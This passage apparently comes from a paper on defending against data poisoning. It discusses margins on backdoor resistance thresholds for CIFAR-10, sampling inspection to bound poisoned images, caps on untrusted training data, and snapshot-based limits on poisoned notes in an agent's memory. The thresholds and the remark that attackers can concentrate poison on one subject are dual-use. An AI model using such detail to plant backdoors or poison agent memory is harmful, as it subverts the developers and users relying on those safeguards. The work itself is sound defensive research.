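The margin of 5 is a judgement, and it has to cover differences between attacks and training recipes, which can be large. Before tuning, the resistance points of the five backdoors on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.006% to 0.256%, a factor of more than 40. An operator who has tested several strong attacks on their own training recipe can justify a smaller margin than one who takes a threshold from a paper. If the sweep used a single weak attack, a modest margin is not enough.

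Inspecting a random sample can help when the limit isn't too low. To be 95% confident that fewer than 140 of the 200,000 images are poisoned, the operator would have to check about 4,300 and find no poison, assuming the inspectors always recognise it. If they missed 86% of it, as Zeng and colleagues' professional labellers did when the poisoned images were correctly labelled, the operator would have to check more than 30,000.

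Capping all untrusted data is stricter, but it doesn't require guessing the number of accounts. If untrusted images make up at most 0.07% of the dataset, poison can't exceed 0.07%, as long as the trusted sources are clean. A developer who trains a language model mostly on public web pages can't do this, and has to plan for the possibility that a backdoor gets in.

An operator can set a similar limit for an agent's memory by keeping verified snapshots. *MemAudit* passed on both tasks at ratios up to 0.15, and a margin of 3 reduces this to 0.05. If the last snapshot had 1,000 verified notes, the agent can add 52 more and ρ will stay within the limit even if all the new notes are poisoned. At that point the operator can check the new notes and take another snapshot, or roll back to the old one. Because an attacker can concentrate on one subject, the operator should apply the same limit to the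 notes on each sensitive subject, such as refunds. When new notes arrive too quickly for anyone to check, the agent can ask a person to confirm purchases and other costly actions, which limits the damage even if the cleaner has failed.
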